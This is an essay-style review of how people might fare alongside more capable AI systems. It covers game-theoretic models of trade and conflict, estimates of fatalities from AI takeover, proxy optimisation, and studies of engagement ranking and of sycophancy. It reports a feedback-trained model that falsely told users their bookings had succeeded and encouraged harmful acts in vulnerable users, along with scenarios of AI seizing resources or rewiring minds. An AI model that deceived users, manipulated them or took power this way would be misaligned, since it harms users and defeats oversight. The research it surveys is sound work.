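In the first row of the table, people are safe because they are useful. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using law to keep people in that position. They would give AI systems that have their own goals the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They assume only that the AI responds to incentives, not that it cares about people.

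Their argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which people and AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would score more if neither did.

A treaty not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose contracts small enough for a court to enforce, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. In their model, each exchange earns both sides 3 points, and an attack ends all future exchanges. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

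This result holds only if the agent is patient enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that adding it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An agent that discounted each exchange by just 0.1% would value all future trade at 3,000, so no number of exchanges would be enough. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact threshold means little, but with any such payoffs, trade would not protect people from a sufficiently impatient agent.

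Trade also does not remove the danger of mutual attack. If one side expects the other to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so it attacks too. War is the only stable outcome without contracts. Contracts make peace stable as well, but each side has to trust the other to choose it.

A patient machine might also trade with people while they are useful and attack when they no longer are. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation is stable only if the game has no end date known in advance. They also concede that if people have nothing left to offer, contract rights will not make people safer, and the machine will do best to seize their resources.

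Salib and Goldstein give some evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither group could cheaply replace the other. Salib and Goldstein also describe the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich Jewish merchants because it could confiscate their wealth. The merchants were valuable trading partners, but the Inquisition gained more by robbing them.

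### Comparative advantage and the partner's land

Salib and Goldstein hope that people will remain useful even after machines surpass them at every task. They rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky tests the principle in *The Sun is big* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

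| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, especially at making buns. If it makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, it saves an hour of work and Sylvania saves five. Similarly, a machine that was better than any human bookkeeper might still pay people to keep its books if its time were worth more on other work.

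The example also shows that trade gives Sylvania little protection. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if seizing Sylvania's land would save two, after accounting for the invasion itself, Freedonia does better by invading. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage compares trade with isolation and does not consider conquest. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the same point about a superintelligence, which need not pay people if it can force them to work or take what they own.

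Even if the machine respected people's property, their wages might be too low to live on. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is some wage at which both sides gain, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that nothing guarantees this wage will be above subsistence. If it were below, only people who owned something to rent out, such as land or power stations, could support themselves.

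The argument for trade also assumes that the machine's own labour is scarce. If a machine can copy itself, it will soon be short of electricity and space instead, and people use both. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and growing food and heating homes take more. People are worth keeping for their work only if they produce more with that power than the machine could. They may meet that condition for a long time, particularly in manual work, but it gets harder to meet as machines become more efficient.

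Animals provide some more hopeful examples. In Ethiopia, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young monkeys, which they could eat. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to clean their teeth. Optimists infer that a powerful machine might likewise find people worth keeping, and they add that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier, as well as conquest. But these need not all become easier at the same rate. Soares also expects a sufficiently capable AI to turn people's atoms into better trading partners, an option the wolves don't have with the monkeys.

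### What a costly fight protects

Fighting people may take a lot of resources even when they are no longer useful. A discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* connects the hope of compromise with a view common among social scientists, that war usually brings heavy losses. If both sides lose something by fighting, some settlement should leave both better off than fighting would.

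A settlement may still leave people with almost nothing. Suppose a machine and humanity dispute 100 units of resources. The machine has a 90% chance of winning them all, and a war would use up 5 units of its own. Fighting would then gain it 85 units on average, so it would give people up to 15 units to avoid a war. If its chance of winning rises to 99.9% and its losses from war fall to 0.1 units, fighting would gain it 99.8 units on average, and it would give up at most 0.2. Compromise remains rational, because the machine would avoid the losses of war and people might prefer 0.2 units to a war they would almost certainly lose.

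A settlement also lasts only as long as the balance of power does. Salib and Goldstein warn that if people expect AI to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack it early, since they would have to concede more later. An AI that understood this would have a reason to distrust people's promises. People can therefore bargain for the most early on, when it is also hardest for them to know what to demand.

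The effort and risk of conflict protect people best when they have little that the machine can use, as in the table's last row. Humans leave most plankton alone for a similar reason, and they left many rainforest species alone until they wanted the timber.

### How much a little care buys

The arguments so far assume that the AI gives people no weight. Christiano thinks such an AI is possible but unlikely, and that a tiny amount of care could make a large difference. In his comment on Soares's post, he guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity already spends more than that on protecting the environment and even on treating fictional characters well. Christiano concludes that an AI's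 slightest preference about people, for or against, would matter more than the resources it could gain by killing them.

Soares replied that his post was about an AI with no such preference. He thinks an AI might well care a little about something *like* humans, but he does not count making an improved imitation of humanity as sparing anyone. The two therefore disagree more about how likely indifference is, and whether any care an AI had would be for actual people, than about what indifference would lead to.

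Whether slight care is enough also depends on the form it takes. In the earlier model, an agent divides 100 units between its goal and people, and its score is (100 − h) + w × ln h, where h is people's share and w is the weight the agent gives them. A small increase in h lowers the first term by one point per unit and raises the second by w/h points per unit, so the agent gives people more until h equals w. An agent with w = 1 leaves people 1 unit out of 100, and one with w = 0.001 leaves them a thousandth of a unit. If they need more than that to survive, they die even though the agent cares about them.

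This result does not depend on the total being 100. If the agent had a hundred trillion units, people would still get only w of them, so a larger universe would not leave them with more.

If the agent instead values every unit in human hands equally, the score is

score = (100 − h) + w × h

Each unit now earns w points if it goes to people and one point if it goes to the goal. The agent therefore gives people everything if w is above 1 and nothing if w is below 1. Even an agent with w = 0.99, which cares almost as much about people as about its goal, gives them nothing.

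People do best when the agent's own goal also has diminishing returns, so that its millionth paperclip matters less to it than its first:

score = ln(100 − h) + w × ln h

The agent then gives people a fixed fraction of its resources, w/(1 + w). With w = 0.001, that is about a tenth of a percent, which would be an enormous amount if the agent owned a galaxy.

| Weight on people (w) | Only welfare has diminishing returns | Neither has | Both have |
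|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 units | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 1 | any share scores the same | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 66.7 |

An agent might also care only whether people survive. If their survival is worth w points to it and requires 0.0001 units, the agent will keep them alive whenever w is above 0.0001, but it won't give them anything beyond survival. Christiano's argument works well for this kind of agent because keeping people alive requires so little. The argument also works when both terms have diminishing returns, but fails when neither does. Nobody knows which of these kinds of preferences, if any, training would produce.

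In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all living people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would be too weak to save them. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs would have a strong enough motive to keep people alive. He then adds the deaths that the takeover itself would cause, and a small chance that the AIs would actively want to kill people.

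Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little. One commenter put that chance at no more than 10–15%. With 15% instead of 85%, the chance that slight care saves people from the AIs' industrial expansion falls from about 70% to 12%. The two estimates rest on different judgements about how training affects a system's goals, not on measurements.

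The same commenter describes an AI that loses one point for every person it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it gives to people. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from using eight million stars. It would therefore delay its expansion to spare everyone now alive, but it would give them only what they needed to survive, and never a star.

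In Greenblatt's argument, even an indifferent AI could have a reason to keep people alive, because other civilizations might pay it to. Soares also considers it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But people can't count on a buyer they know nothing about, and the buyer would decide what happened to them.

Greenblatt lists several reasons why slight care for people can fail to protect them. A machine in a race may have no resources to spare, as in the case of the two competing machines. A machine that discounts the future may lose too much by waiting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a month's delay loses about 0.08% of the value of everything the machine aims to achieve, which is almost a million times more than a billionth. A machine might also never get around to such a small priority, as people and organisations often don't.

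An AI that cares just enough to spare people might also protect very little besides their lives. Greenblatt thinks a slightly motivated AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, since that takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take even fewer. He stresses that even the survivors of a takeover would be disempowered.

### Domination without harm

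Management is the most efficient plan in the table's second row, where people are still useful and the machine can control them with little effort. It may also be the most efficient plan for a machine whose goals give people slight weight but also require ensuring that they can't interfere. In either case, the people being managed might be healthy and comfortable.

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why people might object to this even if they suffered no harm. On his account, one party *dominates* another if it has unchecked power to interfere in the other's choices, even if it never uses that power. A slave with a kindly master may do what he likes, but only because his master allows it, and the master could change his mind.

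Pettit thinks it matters who controls the interference. Suppose a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for it that evening and she refuses, she isn't dominating him, because she is following his instructions. A machine that ran a city's water supply would be like the friend if the residents could change its rules. It would become more like a master if they lost that power, even if the water stayed clean.

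Some philosophers think Pettit asks for too much. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could enslave his neighbours but goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer argues that the giant's strength does not make the neighbours less free if there is almost no chance that he will come back and interfere with them.

An indifferent machine might leave people alone, as Kramer's gentle giant does, but its reason would be that their resources weren't worth the effort of collecting. A more efficient way of mining could change that. Even if freedom depends only on how likely interference is, as Kramer thinks, people would have to keep reassessing what the machine could gain by interfering.

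A machine that aims to benefit people can also dominate them. Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes Machines that manage the world economy and must not let humanity come to harm. The Machines conclude that humanity will fare best if they stay in control, so they quietly reduce the influence of people who oppose them. The economy runs well, but humanity no longer decides its own future.

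Asimov's Machines are not indifferent to people, and a larger weight on welfare would not make them give up control. Suppose a woman's own plans for her life would give her a welfare of 70, and a machine's plans would give her 80. A machine that counts only welfare chooses for her whether the weight on welfare, w, is 0.1 or 10. She keeps the decision only if the machine also values her making it, by more than the 10 points of welfare she would lose. Clark argues more generally that a goal which includes human welfare need not include leaving people in charge.

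Managing people is hard to distinguish from destroying them when an AI can control their minds. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI makes people very different without their informed consent. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. These people would all say in a survey that they were content, so a machine that measured welfare by such surveys would score well by its own measure.

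### Enfeeblement

Machines gaining power and people losing it may each happen without the other. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asks what AI empowerment and human disempowerment mean, and what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. For example, a machine that built an industrial empire around a distant star would be powerful, but people on Earth might still decide as much as they do now.

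People could lose power without having it seized, through what Russell calls *enfeeblement*. They hand over more and more work to machines because the machines do it better, and eventually lose the ability to do it themselves. E. M. Forster described the result in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground and depend on a machine that nobody fully understands. Hendrycks and colleagues count enfeeblement among the catastrophic risks from AI. In a passage that Clark quotes, they describe a world in which humanity "is not flourishing and is no longer in effective control".

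Each generation has to learn practical skills from people who already have them. If machines ran every power station for forty years, the last experienced human operators would retire, and their successors would know the work only from books. People might still have the legal right to take the power stations back, but the risk of a blackout would give them a strong reason never to use it.

People can rely on machines without becoming enfeebled. Most people can't grow their own food, but depending on farmers doesn't leave them worse off, partly because farmers also depend on them and other people can learn to farm. Dependence is more dangerous when it isn't mutual and nobody can take over the work. People could keep some independence by continuing to train human operators, though this would cost money and might look wasteful while the machines worked well.

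An indifferent machine would have no reason to prevent this loss of skill unless it still needed skilled people. It would not have to plan the loss either, since people might give up the skills for convenience. But the loss would change the values in the table, because people's work would no longer be worth 30 points to the machine and they would find it harder to resist. They would also be less of a threat, which would remove one reason to attack them. Whether the machine left them alone would then depend mainly on what their land was worth and how hard it was to take.

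## How people fare under systems that optimise a measure

People could also lose out to a system that, unlike the indifferent machines described so far, does not predict what they will do or plan around them. Companies and governments can rarely measure what they want directly, so they use a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in such as clicks, approval or parcels delivered per hour. A system that strongly optimises the proxy may harm whatever the proxy leaves out, even without ill will or a plan to gain power. This claim is less dramatic than the claim that an optimiser would seize control, but easier to test, because such systems already rank posts and answer questions for millions of people.

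### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when a proxy does harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can change the world only through a robot. She gives the robot a score that covers some of these attributes and omits at least one. The model assumes that:

- she always prefers more of each attribute to less;
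- the attributes compete for limited resources, so once those run out, more of one means less of another;
- each attribute has a minimum;
- the robot keeps going until its score is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.

Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, and score higher, so the world would not have settled yet. The agent dividing a hundred units left people nothing for the same reason.

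One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the site's true value is the sum of all four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers score the system only on revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table uses invented starting values. In it, the two measured attributes rise together, and the two omitted ones fall together to a minimum of zero.

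| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. It then keeps sacrificing diversity and well-being for them after the gains stop justifying the losses, and the site ends up worse than it started. The score rises in every row, so a designer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the score included.

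The first theorem alone doesn't prove that the person ends up worse off, since she might gain more from the measured attributes than she loses from the others. If every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad for her, a second theorem proves that the robot will eventually push her below any given level of well-being, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. It also proves that there is no such guarantee without the condition on large changes. Diminishing returns can satisfy that condition, because each further gain in revenue then matters less to her while the losses mount up.

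The assumption that attributes compete matters because some omitted attributes help to produce the measured ones. Suppose a courier firm's software assigns jobs to riders and scores only parcels delivered per hour. The score doesn't include rest, but tired riders slow down, so the software would shorten breaks only until a further cut reduced deliveries. Protecting a rider's knees over twenty years would not help deliveries in the same way if the firm could easily replace him. Trade between people and machines would likewise protect people only in the respects in which they are useful.

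Real systems also stop well short of the highest possible score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimization power to protect against badly specified objectives. The table shows why that could work, since a system too weak to get past the second row would have done only good.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy measure can cause severe misalignment if it rewards an instrumental goal even slightly. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. By staying at the instrumental goal instead, the agent can average a twentieth of that large reward per step, which is more than it would average by pursuing the final goal.

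Suppose a charity's scorecard gives 100 points for completing a vaccination campaign, which takes 50 months, and 5 points for each month spent raising money. The campaign yields only 2 points a month, so a director who maximised the score would raise money forever and never vaccinate anyone. Money and influence help with most goals, so designers may well be tempted to reward them as signs of progress. An agent trained on such a measure could accumulate resources without having worked out that they were useful.

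### Raising the score by changing the person

Many proxies measure people's reactions, such as clicks or a thumbs-up. A system can raise such a score by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, just as the robot had a reason to make its owner love gravel.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change from one step to the next, and the system's actions can affect how it changes. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, three conspiracy theories in a row score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans more than two steps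 ahead and counts Bob's reaction at each step therefore does best by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the person changes, and it plans far enough ahead, its best plan always involves changing the person.

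Making systems plan only one step ahead would remove some of these incentives but create others. A system that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can predict that disappointed users will stop trusting its recommendations. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. But longer planning can also make it worthwhile for a system to spend weeks changing someone's tastes.

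Another option is to judge everything by the preferences a person started with, but this can trap the person in those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he became. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to convert him back whenever he recovered.

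Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person as she is at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| Satisfy the person as she is at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Satisfy the person as she was at the start | It entrenches her early views, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
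| Satisfy the person she would have become without the system | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| Satisfy her at each moment, but never alter how her preferences develop | In most of the examples, it can do nothing at all |
| Satisfy her in the next step only | It chooses clickbait, and can't carry out long tasks |
| Satisfy the one set of preferences that designers judge correct | Designers have to choose, and the system may still change her |
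| Act only if every version of her would prefer the result to inaction | The versions may agree on nothing |

A total ban on influence would also rule out good teaching and therapy, which are supposed to change people. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which of someone's preferences count when that person changes.

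A system scored on people's reactions has no moral reference point, even though its objective consists entirely of human responses. A person's reactions count only towards its score, so it will favour whichever version of that person raises the score most.

### What engagement ranking selected on Twitter

Twitter was an unusually good place to test whether a ranking system gives people what they say they want, because users could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the newest posts first. In 2023 the ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

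For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants answered questions about both sets of tweets in random order. Comparing the two feeds separated the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

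The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers usually vary. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 would move an answer from the middle to about the 59th percentile, and a rise of 0.75 would move it to about the 77th.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
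| Reader's own anger after all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness after all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so on politics the system kept people reading by selecting tweets they said they wanted less. This supports the claim that optimising a proxy can sacrifice what the proxy leaves out. But across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ones the system chose, so it was far from minimising how well their stated wishes were met.

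Replacing clicks with people's stated wishes would solve only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by how much each reader wanted to see them, the new feed contained less anger and hostility, mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. However, the new feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform with millions to choose from might find more tweets from the other side that are civil.

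The audit measured immediate reactions, which may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of ranking on political polarization over periods of two weeks to three months. The audit's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit is therefore good evidence about what engagement ranking selects, but weaker evidence that ranking changes people the way the system in Carroll and colleagues' example changed Bob.

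### Training a chatbot on approval

A language model has more ways to win approval than a ranking system does, because it can write something new for each user rather than only choosing among things people have already written.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies that got good ratings and away from those that got bad ones.

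Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a ticket booking failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because simulated users couldn't see what had happened and punished it for mentioning the error. It also learned to leave out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree strongly with whatever political opinion the user seemed to hold.

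All users in these experiments would reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a model has 1,000 users, of whom 20 approve only of encouragement and 980 only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 980 approvals, and giving everyone encouragement gets 20. The model can get all 1,000 by telling the two groups apart and giving each what it approves of. The 20 vulnerable users don't have to outweigh the others, because the model can harm these 20 without losing any approvals from the other 980.

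The researchers' countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the model trained on them. The booking assistant then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

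Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, but this model still used the language of concern after training had made its advice harmful.

Experiments with simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real ones, and the researchers designed the vulnerable users to be exploitable. The model was also small by current standards, although the researchers got similar results with the Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues, whom Williams and colleagues cite, tested real human evaluators and found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead their evaluators about factual questions and computer code.

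### People who hand over their judgement

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 to find out how often AI assistants affect people's judgement outside the laboratory.

Under one definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, a woman who wants to save a forest may ask an AI assistant to write her comment for a public consultation. If the comment doesn't express her view and she sends it anyway, her action doesn't fit her values. Merely asking for help, or losing a skill she doesn't need, would not count.

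A conversation rarely reveals what someone deeply values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one point of a human rater's.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
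|---|---|
| A severely vulnerable user, for example in an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |

Even at these low rates, if an assistant held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

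The assistant most often put users' beliefs at risk by agreeing too readily, and it rarely made things up. Some users described coincidences as proof that someone was persecuting them, and the assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked it for the exact wording of messages to their partners, sent those messages, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret, as one would expect if they still held them.

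Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Developers train assistants on scores from preference models, which predict what people will like. One such model sometimes favoured the more disempowering of two replies, even though its developers had trained it to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. The incentive that Williams and colleagues built into their simulations therefore seems to exist among real users, but Sharma's study doesn't establish that it caused Claude's behaviour. Disempowerment potential rose during the period, particularly after May 2025. The researchers are unsure why, and the mix of people who give ratings may have changed.

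These people kept the power to decide, but the evidence suggests they used it to do what the assistant suggested. They could close the conversation, and most of them had asked for the advice. This is a milder problem than a machine taking control away from people. Some may prefer to follow the assistant, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the approval ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

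### Institutions that no longer need people

Firms and governments also pursue measures such as profit and tax revenue, and they serve people partly because they need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need. Humanity might then permanently lose its influence without any machine seizing power or any sudden jump in AI capabilities.

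Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions serving them. People do this explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider the implicit kind more important, and also easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Wages make up about 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending about 70%. Firms pay people to work, and people spend their wages on things they want, so what firms produce matches what people want fairly closely. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose business to faster rivals. Young people would also have less reason to train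 for jobs that machines might soon do, which would make them even easier to replace. Falling wages might come too late to serve as a warning, because in one simplified model wages rise while automation is partial and collapse shortly before it is complete.

A similar argument applies to governments. Rulers have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20% from taxes on companies. A general strike would threaten most of its revenue. If automation reversed those figures, the same strike would threaten a fifth of it, and the government could more easily outlast the strikers.

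Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to survive and spread. This limited the harm ideas could do, since an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, a destructive idea could flourish without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues mention a small early case, the hostile and manipulative "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People wrote about it online in 2023, their accounts entered later training data, and other companies' models now imitate it with little prompting.

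Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. Voters might want a law to protect jobs, but companies enriched by AI could spend money to change both the law and the voters' minds. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of what happens. It could also be *absolute*, in which people can't afford food or land because machines put the same resources to more profitable use. Relative disempowerment could be mistaken for success, since the economy would be growing quickly.

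*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and Kasirzadeh's related one, notes that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption needs defending because AI development relies on chip factories, power grids and courts that enforce contracts. If these institutions worked badly without human participation, progress might slow and give people time to recover. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that in their scenario the institutions may work very well, but not for people. That reply fits their account of the economy better than it fits an account in which AI erodes institutions until they collapse.

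Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most of them do no paid work and few could fight in a war, yet many democracies treat them generously. Votes and a sense of fairness can evidently protect a minority whom the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old, and they depend on a state that still needs those workers, so their example doesn't show that the same protections would be enough if nobody's work were needed.

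Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They think that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough, because an obedient system would still help its firm replace workers. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that before people compete with independent machines, they may compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but tend to reflect the assistant's judgement more than that of their human members, important work could drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it.

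### Whether the indifference belongs to the machine

People chose all these measures and can change them. LeCun pointed out to Russell that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks. On this view, the harm comes from owners who don't care enough to choose a better measure, and calling the machine indifferent hides their responsibility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives this objection some support. They show that a person can keep gaining from an imperfect robot if she updates its score often enough. At each update, she should include the attributes for which an extra unit of resources would add the most value. In the content example, the designers should start by rewarding revenue and engagement quality, which stand at 1, while diversity and well-being stand at 7. When all four reach 5, an extra unit of resources adds the same value to each, and the designers should stop. If they have already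 gone too far, they should reward diversity and well-being until the balance returns.

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The robot must not waste resources, because otherwise it might destroy a great deal of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in its score, and the safest policy would be to switch it off at once. It must change the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, and it must leave people able to change how it is scored. The designers must also notice what is happening to things they don't measure, which is hard when those things are as vague as a community's well-being.

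Even a perfect update helps only the person who makes it. If the courier firm wants only fast deliveries, its software already has the objective the firm intended, and a better algorithm would wear the riders out faster. The objection is right about such cases. The riders need a union, a law or a different employer more than they need better software. Users of a social network are in a similar position if its owners care only about how much time people spend there.

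The harm Williams and colleagues found could occur even if the developer cared about users. A developer might want a harmless chatbot, add safety examples, filter the data, pass the standard tests and still release a model that encouraged harmful behaviour in its most vulnerable users, because training rewards only approval. Competition can also lead owners to act against their own preferences. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a manager who would prefer to keep human staff may replace them because a rival already has. No single owner can change the measure for everyone, though firms could agree on different rules or a government could impose them.

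People can therefore correct many of today's systems, as long as they notice the harm and those with the authority to fix it are willing to. Nothing in these studies suggests that a ranking system or a chatbot resisted a change to its measure. But a system that shapes what people want may keep its measure without resisting, because once it has converted Bob, he will complain if anyone takes the conspiracy theories away.

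## What AI agents have done when people stood in the way

Unlike those ranking systems and chatbots, AI agents sometimes have to deal with a person who is trying to stop them. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. Researchers have tested how models respond when asked what they would do about an obstacle, and how they act when someone is about to interfere. In July 2026, agents under test also acted against real companies and people, which the testers had not intended.

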